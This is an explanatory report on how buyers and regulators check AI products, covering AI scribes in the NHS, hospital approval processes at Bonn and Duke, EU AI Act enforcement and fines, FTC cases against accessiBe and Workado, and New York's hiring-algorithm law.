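A hospital also needs to know whether anyone outside the company has had to examine the product. Whether an outside examination is required depends largely on what the maker claims the product is for.

MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) illustrates the British rule with two identical AI scribes that only summarise conversations between doctors and patients. One maker describes its scribe as help with paperwork, so it is not a medical device. The other advertises that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", so the same software is a medical device. The MHRA looks at labels, instructions, websites and sales presentations. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product if its maker makes medical claims elsewhere.

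The maker then has to work out the device's class. In Britain, it can declare for itself that a Class I device conforms, but an approved body must certify devices in Class IIa and above. Software belongs in Class IIa or above if it allows direct diagnosis, which includes supplying decisive information for a diagnosis. Most other device software is Class I. The EU is stricter, because Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, where a notified body must certify it. Makers can generally declare conformity themselves only for the remaining software, which is in Class I.

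| What the clinic assistant is for | Great Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Finding passages in the clinic's protocols | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Calculating a patient's dose | A device, arguably Class I, which the maker may declare itself | Class IIa or higher, with a notified body |
| Suggesting a diagnosis | Class IIa or higher, with an approved body | Class IIa or higher, with a notified body |

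The British entry for dosing is uncertain. According to Essex LMC, NHS England's 2025 requirements put any scribe that performs calculations in at least Class IIa.

In the EU, Class I software needs no third-party assessment, so it usually avoids the AI Act's high-risk rules as well. A vendor that understates what its product does can therefore escape both.

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objects that similar tools may face different rules because of their marketing. It argues that even a plain summary involves judgement, because the software selects what is important enough to include. This is a fair criticism, since doctors may rely on a summary whatever its maker intended. The claims still matter, though, because a maker that promises better diagnoses ought to prove it. The MHRA would also treat a scribe with a button for suggested diagnoses as a device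 even if its maker called it an administrative tool. A hospital should therefore try every feature itself rather than rely on the product description.

Class I status is weak evidence of safety, since the class also includes bandages and examination lights. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool in this class produced false information about a patient. A clinician was supposed to review the output, but the practice apparently failed to deal with the errors before they entered the patient's record.

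### England's list of AI scribes

England's health service leaves most checks to buyers. In June 2025 NHS England sent a letter warning hospitals and family doctors about AI scribes that did not meet its standards. It wrote that such products were "still being widely used in clinical practice" and that many vendors failed to meet basic governance standards, according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. NHS England added that liability for a non-compliant product would fall on the hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician (Patient Safety Learning, 2025). Buyers had to avoid non-compliant products without a national list of vendors that had shown evidence of meeting the standards.

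NHS England published such a list in January 2026. Its chief clinical information officer called the list a "tactical response" to the use of these tools, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. The list began with 19 suppliers (NHS England, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026) and had grown to 30 by 8 October.

Suppliers self-certify for the registry. NHS England's procurement notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, lists what they must submit. Buyers must still take the steps in the hospital guidance.

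| Subject | What the supplier submits | What the hospital must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | An assessment against the NHS's standard criteria for digital products, with the certificates they require | Write its own safety case and list of hazards, and assess the risks to patients' data |
| Benefit | Case studies or reports from the NHS | Judge whether the results apply to its own patients and staff |
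| Features | A video demonstration | Make sure the tool works with its patient records system |
| Performance | A description of how the supplier monitors the product | Audit a sample of notes and review incident reports |

NHS England carries out only "preliminary completion checks" on these submissions. The phrase suggests that staff confirm the required documents are included, and nothing in the notice indicates that they test a scribe's accuracy. NHS England does not endorse any of the suppliers, and its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* leaves "all assurance and decision-making" to the local organisation. The registry still saves buyers time, because they can request a supplier's evidence from one office. It is less useful to patients, because the public page gives only the suppliers' names.

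The rules also became harder to follow on 29 July 2026, when the MHRA announced that scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. NHS England revised its hospital guidance to match and now expects registration with the MHRA "as applicable". But the version of its procurement notice published the same day still required every supplier to have Class I status. A hospital should therefore ask each listed supplier whether its product is a registered device, and for which functions.

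The MHRA's decision makes the clinician's review more important. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics complain that doctors now have to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. A month later, Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, published examples of mistakes that had got past this review. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient who was told of nerve damage because a scribe had dropped the word "null" from a test result. Another scribe recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Patients often spotted the errors themselves. These examples show that a tired reader can easily approve a fluent note with one wrong word, but they don't give an error rate, and it isn't clear whether the tools were on the registry.

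Hospitals are also under pressure from NHS England, which has directed them to deploy these tools "at pace". In September 2026 a national commission on AI in health care recommended a staged rollout and continuous monitoring instead, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026).

### How much evidence makers publish

A hospital that can't run its own study can look for published ones. The best counts of such studies for CE-marked products come from radiology. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen et al., 2021) examined 100 CE-marked AI products and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. Only 18 had evidence beyond technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, such as an effect on doctors' decisions or patients' health.

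Antonissen and colleagues (2025) repeated the review with the 173 products on the market in 2023. Of these, 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper, up from 36%, and 31% had evidence beyond accuracy, up from 18%. Fewer than half of the papers were independent of the vendors.

So a buyer in 2023 would have found no journal papers on about a third of the products, even though all of them had a CE mark. The makers may have shown unpublished studies to a notified body. These products mostly analyse scans, and their makers usually train their own models, so the share with published evidence may be lower for wrapper products.

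### Approval at a hospital in Bonn

Some large hospitals avoid part of the problem by running the software themselves. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how University Hospital Bonn's radiology department installed DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download, on a server with eight specialised Nvidia processors. Patient data stays inside the hospital, and nobody outside can change the model.

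Five parts of the hospital had to agree:

- The board of directors approved the funding and the use of hospital computers.
- The data protection officer required an assessment of how data would move through the system, and a limit of 30 days on storing chats.
- The information security officer required a live audit.
- The works council, which represents employees, insisted that use stay voluntary and that managers not track it.
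- The compliance department classified the hospital as a deployer under the AI Act and made a course on AI compulsory for users.

The compliance department's conclusion is debatable, because under the German guide for small firms the hospital would probably count as the provider. The difference is small for low-risk uses, but it would matter a great deal if doctors began using the system for diagnosis.

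Most of these approvals concerned data, security and staff, not the quality of the answers. The hospital examined quality in a one-week trial in July 2025, when 22 radiologists could use ten ready-made prompts in their daily work. Afterwards they reported any critical errors, meaning mistakes that could harm a patient if uncorrected. They reported none for six of the ten tasks, including translation and simplifying reports. The worst task was writing a conclusion from a list of findings, where three of the 16 radiologists who tried it reported at least one critical error. The trial relied on busy users noticing mistakes, so the true number could be higher. But the trial was good enough to separate safer tasks, where the model reworks a text it is given, from riskier ones, where it has to add something new.

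### Staged approval at Duke

Duke University Health System, a group of hospitals in North Carolina, tests the quality of answers more systematically. It built Scout, a tool that searches a patient's record with a language model and cites a source for each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duke first ran a randomised trial, in which Scout reduced the time needed for a task by 37.6% without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found none invented, which is consistent with a true invention rate of up to about 1.6% if the claims were independent. A security review followed from January to April 2026, and in July Duke opened Scout to more than 8,000 doctors and other practitioners.

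Users can save an instruction, such as one for drafting a discharge summary, and share it with colleagues. The evidence Duke requires increases with the number of users:

| Users | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond Scout's general approval, but the user checks every answer |
| About 1–5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patient cases |
| About 6–20 (limited launch) | At least 30 evaluated runs, also covering safety, and teaching material for users |
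| Everyone who needs the task | Approval by the health system, then continuing automated checks |

The early thresholds are low. If each of the five cases is scored as a pass or fail, all five must pass, because four out of five is only 80%. But a task that works 70% of the time would still pass about one time in six. Thirty runs without a failure are stronger evidence, but they rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. By August 2026, only two of the 752 tasks users had saved had completed the final stage. For most of the others, the main safeguard is still a clinician who reads the answer carefully, as it is for England's AI scribes.

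Staged testing caught a serious fault. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating the discharge summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added up the doses incorrectly. The results looked plausible, so only people familiar with clinical notes could spot the problem. Duke changed the task so that it copied medication details word for word and never calculated a dose, then applied the same rule to all of Scout. No incorrect summary had reached a patient's record.

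### What a small clinic could copy

The clinic that buys the assistant could copy more of Duke's method than of Bonn's. Testing 30 dosage questions needs no special hardware and would take two and a half hours if a doctor spent five minutes checking each answer. At Scout's average cost of $1.12 per task in early August 2026, the computing for 30 runs would cost about $34. The clinic could start with one doctor, expand to five, and open the assistant to everyone only after the test. It already employs people who can recognise a wrong dose, which was the skill that mattered in Duke's case. It could also ask the vendor to adopt Duke's rule against calculating doses.

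Repeating the test is harder. If the vendor updates the assistant every month, repeating the test after each update would take 30 hours a year. The clinic also has nobody to do what Duke's security staff did for four months. They tried to extract other patients' data, for example, and found that the audit logs needed better protection. Bonn has published its software, including versions that run on a single consumer-grade processor, but a clinic would still need someone to install and maintain it and respond to security problems.

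Sharing the work would help most with these tasks. If 200 clinics using the same assistant jointly paid for 100 hours of testing, the upper end of what many projects in Singapore's pilot needed, each would pay for half an hour. Each clinic would still have to test the assistant on its own protocols.

Health services already share some of this work. Before a product can connect to family doctors' record systems in England, NHS England and the suppliers of those systems review its safety case, data protection assessment and any device registration. The reviewers may also ask for safety documents from companies that process data for the vendor, which could include a company that supplies the AI model. According to Essex LMC, delays in this review have left practices with an uneven choice of products. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* also promises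 example hazard lists and safety cases during 2026 and 2027. According to a tender notice on Patterno, Germany's health ministry is buying reference conformity documents for a health AI application and plans to publish them for reuse.

Joint purchasing goes further because it also adds bargaining power. A vendor is much less likely to refuse an audit by a whole region than by one clinic. NHS England's Midlands region has chosen a single supplier of AI scribes (Robinson, 2026, *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*). Wales is setting up one agreement for hospitals and family doctors, worth £10 million according to Stotles' *Ambient Voice Technology (“AVT”) Solutions*. If a region's assessors miss a fault, however, every member buys a faulty product. The Welsh approach may be safer because it leaves room for several suppliers.

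Model contract clauses offer small buyers some of the same protection without a joint purchase. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission drafted the *EU model contractual AI clauses* (2025), with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover matters such as documentation, human oversight and audits, but leave price and liability to the rest of the contract. A private clinic could adapt them instead of paying a lawyer to write new ones. If many clinics used the same wording, the vendor could prepare one set of documents for all of them. It could also show its model company that hundreds of customers expect notice before a model changes.

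## Checks by public authorities

A clinic can examine only the records that its contract lets it see. Public authorities can demand records from an unwilling vendor and take its product off the market. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities check whether a product meets the legal requirements. Under the law on misleading claims, consumer agencies and courts can act on a vendor's advertising, even if it mentions only voluntary texts such as the OECD principles.

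### How a case under the AI Act starts

Market surveillance authorities don't approve products before sale, so a case usually starts with information about a product already in use. The amended text that Osborne Clarke published provides for several sources:

- **Complaints.** Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't guarantee an investigation.
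- **Incident reports.** Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them, or within 10 days if someone has died.
- **Other public bodies.** An equality body, for example, can obtain a vendor's documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't settle the matter, it can ask for a technical test.
- **The EU database.** The authority can look for vendors that have registered a doubtful exemption from the high-risk rules.

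EU product law also lets authorities open investigations on their own initiative and obtain samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do the sampling remotely. An inspector could open an account with the CV vendor as an ordinary recruiter and upload 100 pairs of invented CVs, identical within each pair except for the applicant's age. The vendor could not prepare for this test as it could for a written request for documents.

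### What an authority can inspect

Under Article 74, the provider of a high-risk system must give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing, as far as the authority needs them. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and if checks based on the documents and data have failed to settle the question.

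The CV tool's prompt may be the most revealing item. An instruction to "prefer recent graduates" would largely explain why older applicants rank low. The Act doesn't specify whether a prompt counts as documentation, which the authority can get immediately, or as source code.

The vendor can't hand over the upstream model's training data because it never had it. If the authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office must respond within 30 days with the information it considers relevant.

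### Systems that present a risk

Article 79 covers AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose that in 2028 a 58-year-old applicant complains about the CV tool, and an inspector's invented CVs confirm that it ranks older people lower. The case would then go as follows:

1. The authority evaluates the tool against all the requirements that apply to it, and involves the national body responsible for equal treatment.
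2. If the tool fails, the authority orders the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it. The vendor has at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law sets a shorter period.
3. The vendor must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, including those outside the complainant's country.
4. If the vendor does too little, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the tool in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
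5. If neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the tool too. If one of them objects, the Commission decides.

Fifteen working days is a short time for a wrapper company to fix bias that comes from the upstream model. The CV vendor could switch off the ranking and leave the rest of the tool running, or move to another model and retest everything.

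Under Article 82, an authority can demand changes to a high-risk system that presents a risk, even if the system meets every requirement and has a correct declaration of conformity. Article 83 covers missing or incorrect paperwork. If the CV vendor has no declaration, CE mark or database entry, the authority orders it to fix the problem, and can take the tool off the market if it doesn't. An inspector can find most of these faults without testing the tool, so they will probably make up a large share of early cases.

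The authority for medical devices would normally check the dosing assistant. That authority would use the procedures in medical device law where they offer equivalent protection.

### Systems wrongly declared not high-risk

Article 80 deals with vendors that misuse the exemption in Article 6(3), which frees some products on the Annex III list from the high-risk rules. If the CV vendor registered its ranking tool as a "narrow procedural task", the authority could review that classification and order the vendor to meet the high-risk requirements by a set date.

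The article provides for a fine if the vendor misses that date, or if it chose the wrong category in order to avoid the rules. A vendor that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time fits neither case, although the authority might still fine it for the duties it neglected in the meantime. Intent is hard to prove from outside, but the vendor was required to write down its reasons before the sale. Profiling rules out the exemption, so a memo that never mentions it would at least be suspicious.

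Article 80 doesn't mention a vendor that decided its product isn't on the list. Such a vendor won't have registered the product, so the authority would first have to learn that it exists. The authority could then use Article 79 if the product presented a risk.

### Fines for a company of eight

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets three ceilings on fines, each given as a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The higher of the two is the limit for large companies, and the lower is the limit for small and medium-sized firms.

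| Breach | Ceilings in the Act | Company with €10 billion turnover | Clinic vendor with €2 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €700 million | €140,000 |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €300 million | €60,000 |
| False or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million | €20,000 |

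For a firm with a turnover below €500 million, 3% of turnover is always less than €15 million, so the €15 million figure that often appears in headlines is irrelevant to most wrapper companies. On a literal reading, a start-up with no turnover in the previous year has a ceiling of zero. An authority could still withdraw its product, which might harm the company more than a fine.

These fines are maximums. Authorities must also consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate, and whether the vendor cooperated. How well the fines deter vendors depends partly on how likely an inspection is.

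None of these fines applies to an exaggerated slogan in itself. A vendor that writes "aligned with WHO guidance" but ignores the guidance does not break the AI Act by doing so.

### Who supervises the model and who supervises the vendor

The AI Office enforces the duties of companies that supply general-purpose models. It can request their documents, evaluate a model through an API and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it. Since the Digital Omnibus, it also has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on their provider's own model, and for systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

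National authorities normally supervise wrapper companies. If a model company sells its own office assistant, the AI Office supervises both the model and the assistant, but if the clinic vendor builds a similar assistant on the same model, the AI Office supervises only the model and a national authority supervises the assistant. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that national authorities also supervise some systems whose provider made the model, such as those in medical devices.

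Under Article 89, the clinic vendor can complain to the AI Office if the company that supplies its model breaks the Act, for example by withholding information it must give to firms that build on the model. Complaining is free, but a vendor that depends on one supplier may hesitate to do it.

Outsiders may learn more about the AI Office's cases than about national ones. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliant systems, including the companies' names and any penalties. Articles 79 and 80 do not require this of national authorities, so a clinic might never hear that a national authority had investigated its vendor.

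### How many authorities are ready

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight of 27 countries on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. That list, the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, puts an asterisk next to countries that have yet to adopt their designation decisions.

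The latest full count seems to be from 17 June 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees notified bodies. Twelve had taken some steps, such as proposing a law or choosing one of the two authorities, and six had designated neither. All 27 had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights. Some countries have probably caught up since June, but *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), dated 1 September, still describes member states as building their enforcement systems.

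It is also hard to tell from a designation how much capacity an authority has. Ireland was among the first countries to be ready, with about 15 authorities, according to Euronews (2025). This division lets specialist regulators handle products they understand, but each of the 15 may need someone who can test a language model. There seem to be no published figures for how many people work on the AI Act in national authorities, and no published national case against a vendor under the Act.

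The lack of cases isn't evidence that vendors comply. The articles on national enforcement have applied only since August 2026, and the high-risk requirements start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, authorities can act mainly on the transparency duties and on banned practices, which include new prohibitions from 2 December 2026. If the clinic assistant has no AI notice where the Act requires one, an authority can already order the vendor to add it.

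### The EU blacklist of misleading practices

The EU's main consumer law on advertising, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, prohibits false or deceptive statements that are likely to change a buyer's decision. It also blacklists some practices as always unfair, so an authority doesn't have to show that they influenced anyone. Four of these practices are particularly relevant to AI vendors.

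| Blacklisted practice | Invented example | Who could settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have signed a code of conduct | A vendor calls itself a signatory of a code that only its model company signed | The organisation that keeps the list of signatories |
| Displaying a quality mark without authorisation | A certifier's mark from an audit that never took place | The certifier |
| Claiming that a public or other body endorsed a code | "Our industry's AI ethics code, endorsed by the European Commission" | The Commission |
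| Claiming that a public or private body approved the product | "The WHO-approved symptom checker" | WHO |

The list works for voluntary texts because none of its four questions depends on the product's quality. Establishing that WHO never approved a symptom checker, for example, does not require deciding what "transparency" means.

But the directive protects consumers, and the clinic is a business. A patient who buys a symptom checker can rely on the blacklist, but a clinic that buys the assistant generally can't, although some countries extend parts of their consumer law to businesses. A separate 2006 directive on misleading advertising covers sales between companies. It has no blacklist, so a court asks whether the advertising is likely to deceive its readers and affect their economic behaviour, or to harm a competitor. A rival that paid for proper tests could therefore take the clinic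 vendor to court. Under both directives, the court or authority can require an advertiser to prove its factual claims.

### Evidence before advertising in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, said in a 1984 policy statement that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, such as laboratory tests, the company must have at least that proof.

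A vendor can therefore break the law with a claim that later turns out to be true. If the clinic vendor advertises "under 1% dosage errors" in March but doesn't test the assistant until June, a perfect result in June doesn't justify the March advertisement. The FTC can also act on claims that an advertisement only implies. Two cases from 2025 show how it applies these rules to AI products.

### accessiBe and the accessibility guidelines

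accessiBe, a company founded in Israel in 2018, sold accessWidget, software that website owners could add with one line of code. Most customers bought a plan costing $49 a month or $490 a year. accessiBe promised that their sites would comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. One part of the software would meet 30% of the requirements immediately. AI would handle the other 70% within 48 hours, then rescan the site every day.

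The guidelines are far more specific than the OECD principles. According to the Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, the most widely used version has 72 success criteria, each with an objective test and a level of A, AA or AAA. One criterion requires that people can operate a website without a mouse. The FTC treated a site as compliant only if it met every relevant criterion at levels A and AA, so a single failure was enough to disprove the claim for that site.

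Manual tests found many failures on sites that used accessWidget. The software described a picture of steak as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" and read a five-star rating aloud as a "previous" button. Some forms trapped keyboard users. accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they tested. This is probably the most damaging part of the complaint, because it suggests the company had evidence against its own advertising.

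The FTC also objected to how accessiBe spread the claim. The company paid $1,900 for a favourable review on a web design blog and approved the text before publication, but the review looked independent and at first disclosed no connection. accessiBe mentioned some of the software's limits, such as its inability to fix PDF files, but in places like its terms of service, far from the main promise.

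In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission approved a final order requiring accessiBe to pay $1 million. The order bars the company from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has evidence. When the Commission proposed the settlement, it said each later violation could cost up to $51,744. PYMNTS's *FTC Alleges AccessiBe Made Deceptive Claims About Web Accessibility Tool* quotes accessiBe's reply that the complaint did not challenge its ability to make sites comply with American disability law, which is a different claim from the one about the guidelines.

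The FTC's case against accessiBe was slow. The company was advertising automatic compliance at level AA by March 2020, but the FTC did not tell it about the investigation until November 2022, and the final order came more than two years after that. Complaints from disabled users may have helped start the investigation. LFLegal, a website on disability law, names the lawyer Haben Girma among those who complained.

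### Workado and a borrowed accuracy score

Workado is closer to a typical wrapper company. It sold a tool meant to detect AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built, trained or adapted the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it for anyone to use.

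The students had trained the model to recognise machine-written academic text. They used research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, and that it could recognise text from other models, such as Claude and GPT-4. Its customers mostly submitted marketing copy, but Workado never tested the detector on marketing copy and relied on the students' published result for academic writing.

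The students had also published much worse results for other kinds of text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. A Federal Trade Commission official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss".

That comparison is a little unfair to the students' model. If both figures come from the same test and half of its texts were AI-written, the share of human texts that the model got right, x, follows from the overall accuracy:

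(53.2% + x) ÷ 2 = 74.5%

This gives x = 95.8%. The model missed nearly half of the AI-written texts but seldom labelled human writing as AI-written, whereas a coin flip would misclassify half of each. Workado's 98.3% was still far too high for the text its customers submitted.

Workado settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. It may advertise the effectiveness of its AI detectors only if it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it had to email customers about the settlement. The main terms the FTC listed include no payment. The agency's analysis of the proposed order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), describes a further duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim, which any vendor could do voluntarily.

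The clinic vendor would make Workado's mistake if it presented the model company's medical exam score as the accuracy of its own assistant.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the FTC's evidence. They still show that the FTC will pursue fairly small software sellers, and that it treats a claim to meet a voluntary technical standard as a statement of fact.

### Whether "aligned with OECD principles" can be false in law

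accessiBe's promise was easy to disprove because the guidelines contain 72 criteria and "compliant" means meeting all that apply. "Aligned with the OECD AI Principles" has neither advantage.

Under EU consumer law, a company misleads consumers if it says that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it, provided the breach could affect their decisions. The commitment must be firm and verifiable. The OECD principles are probably too loosely worded to pass this test. The Hiroshima code of conduct is a better candidate because companies publicly commit to it, although a court would still have to find a firm commitment in the part that the company broke.

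A regulator could instead rely on what the phrase implies. A clinic manager might reasonably take "aligned with OECD principles" to mean that someone compared the product with the principles. If nobody at the vendor had read them, the FTC could argue that the implied claim had no basis. The vendor would answer that the phrase expresses only a general attitude and that no buyer should take it as fact. No reported case seems to have decided this question for the OECD principles, and the vendor probably has the better argument if the phrase appears on its own.

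But the phrase becomes much riskier beside an OECD logo, or in an answer to a clinic that asked what testing the vendor had done. A plain contradiction between the claim and the vendor's conduct would also matter. The OECD wants people to know when they are dealing with an AI, so a vendor that claims alignment while passing off its chatbot as a human nurse would be deceiving people about a fact.

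More precise wording gives buyers more protection. "We assessed version 3.2 against the OECD principles in May" is false if no assessment took place, and "every dosage answer shows its source" is false if some don't. The law therefore gives a cautious vendor a reason to stay vague, but buyers can ask for a precise statement and write it into the contract.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

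Even a clear legal duty achieves little if the authority enforcing it misses breaches. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. Employers must have the software independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary and tell candidates that they use it, but the law doesn't require a good audit result. Each violation can be fined up to $1,500 a day.

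For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents as a job seeker would, about five months after the law took effect. Of 391 employers, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice. A missing document doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use such software, might have sent its notices by email, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool.

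The law applies only if the software's output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could use the same product, but only one might need an audit, because it gives the product's score more weight than anything else. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or doesn't fall under it. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the term for this uncertainty.

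The few published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a worse result had reason to keep it private. Publishing it could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than a year of daily fines for one violation (up to $547,500).

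The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the main findings for the law's first two years:

- The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems.
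- When the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department.
- Department staff did not use their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

If all 17 problems were real breaches, the department caught at most about 6% of them. Several of the problems could concern the same company, so the figures don't show what share of the 32 companies broke the law. The department didn't need special powers to find the problems, because the audits were already public. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

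EU authorities have some advantages. They can demand a vendor's files and test its product without waiting for a complaint, and the Commission's draft guidelines treat a CV-ranking tool as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. But the AI Act also lets companies decide first whether its strictest rules apply to them, and much of what an EU inspector reviews will be secret. Students and state auditors could check the New York department's work because the documents were online. An EU authority would have to arrange such checks itself, for example by having a second inspector re-examine a random sample of closed files and by making test calls to its own complaints line.

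## Whether checking can scale to thousands of vendors

New York's department had trouble checking 32 companies' published audits. European authorities may have to check thousands of AI vendors, many of which change their products every few weeks. They can't examine every product by hand, so they need to know which checks require an expert and which can be done by a machine, a customer or the vendor.

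### Notified bodies and the queue for medical devices

Most high-risk AI products don't need an outside assessor (a "notified body"), but medical software such as the dosing assistant generally does. Before the AI Act became law, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues warned the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that suitable notified bodies were "in extremely short supply". They expected assessments to cost more in the Act's early years, because training and equipment could be too expensive for small notified bodies. They also noted that testing software exhaustively is considered impossible, so even a qualified assessor has to choose what to test.

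It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. The Commission lists them in a public database, NANDO, where a buyer can look up a particular body. Recent accounts mostly describe delays. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries are behind in appointing the authorities that approve assessors of AI-enabled devices. In the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), lawmakers acknowledge that such delays have made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

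Medical device law shows what can happen when demand for assessors outgrows supply. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, and many devices that already had certificates needed new ones. The European Commission's *Cost savings* (2025), a staff paper on simplifying those rules, describes bottlenecks at notified bodies and longer certification times. Surveys for the Commission have commonly found waits of 13 to 18 months between application and certificate. The EU had to postpone its deadlines to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones.

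Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology manufacturers, 90% of them small or medium-sized. *The EU Commission says this will save €2.1 billion*, a statement from the notified bodies' own association, Team-NB, counts 50 notified bodies with a combined revenue of about €475 million in 2024. That is about one body for every 760 manufacturers, although many manufacturers sell only low-risk devices and don't need one.

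The number of AI products that need a notified body may not be very large. If 100 of 5,000 wrapper companies sold such a product, 50 competent bodies would have two each. Frequent product changes are a harder problem. If the dosing assistant's vendor releases an update every month, it will release more than a dozen versions during the 13 to 18 months it waits for a certificate. By then, the model company may also have retired the model that the vendor used in its application.

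### What compliance costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a compliance cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system, for systems that already follow product-safety and quality-management rules. It attributes the figure to the European Commission but doesn't name the original document.

The range that Mills reports doesn't match the main figures from the Commission's 2021 work. The Commission's impact assessment gave a theoretical maximum of about €10,000 for companies that follow standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Renda and colleagues, whose study supported the assessment, estimated €29,277 a year for a system that cost €170,000 to develop. They expected this to fall by about 36%, to roughly €18,700, after allowing for learning and for work that companies would do anyway. Adding their estimate for a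 third-party examination brings the total to between €35,500 and €41,700, close to the top of Mills's range. The range may combine costs of this kind, but this is a guess.

The estimate of €29,277 has five parts:

- €10,733 for robustness and accuracy;
- €7,764 for human oversight;
- €4,390 for documents and records;
- €3,627 for information to users;
- €2,763 for training data.

More than a third of the money would therefore go to robustness and accuracy, which are also what most of the evidence a buyer would want is about. Renda and colleagues did not include outside legal advice, which a company of eight people would probably need.

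The quality management system could cost much more. The table applies Renda and colleagues' estimates to a vendor with a turnover of €2 million.

| Item | Estimated cost | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| One year's compliance for one system, after the 36% reduction | €18,700 | 0.9% |
| Third-party examination, if the product needs one | €16,800–23,000 | 0.8–1.2% |
| A new quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | 10–17% |
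| Its upkeep each year | €71,400 | 3.6% |

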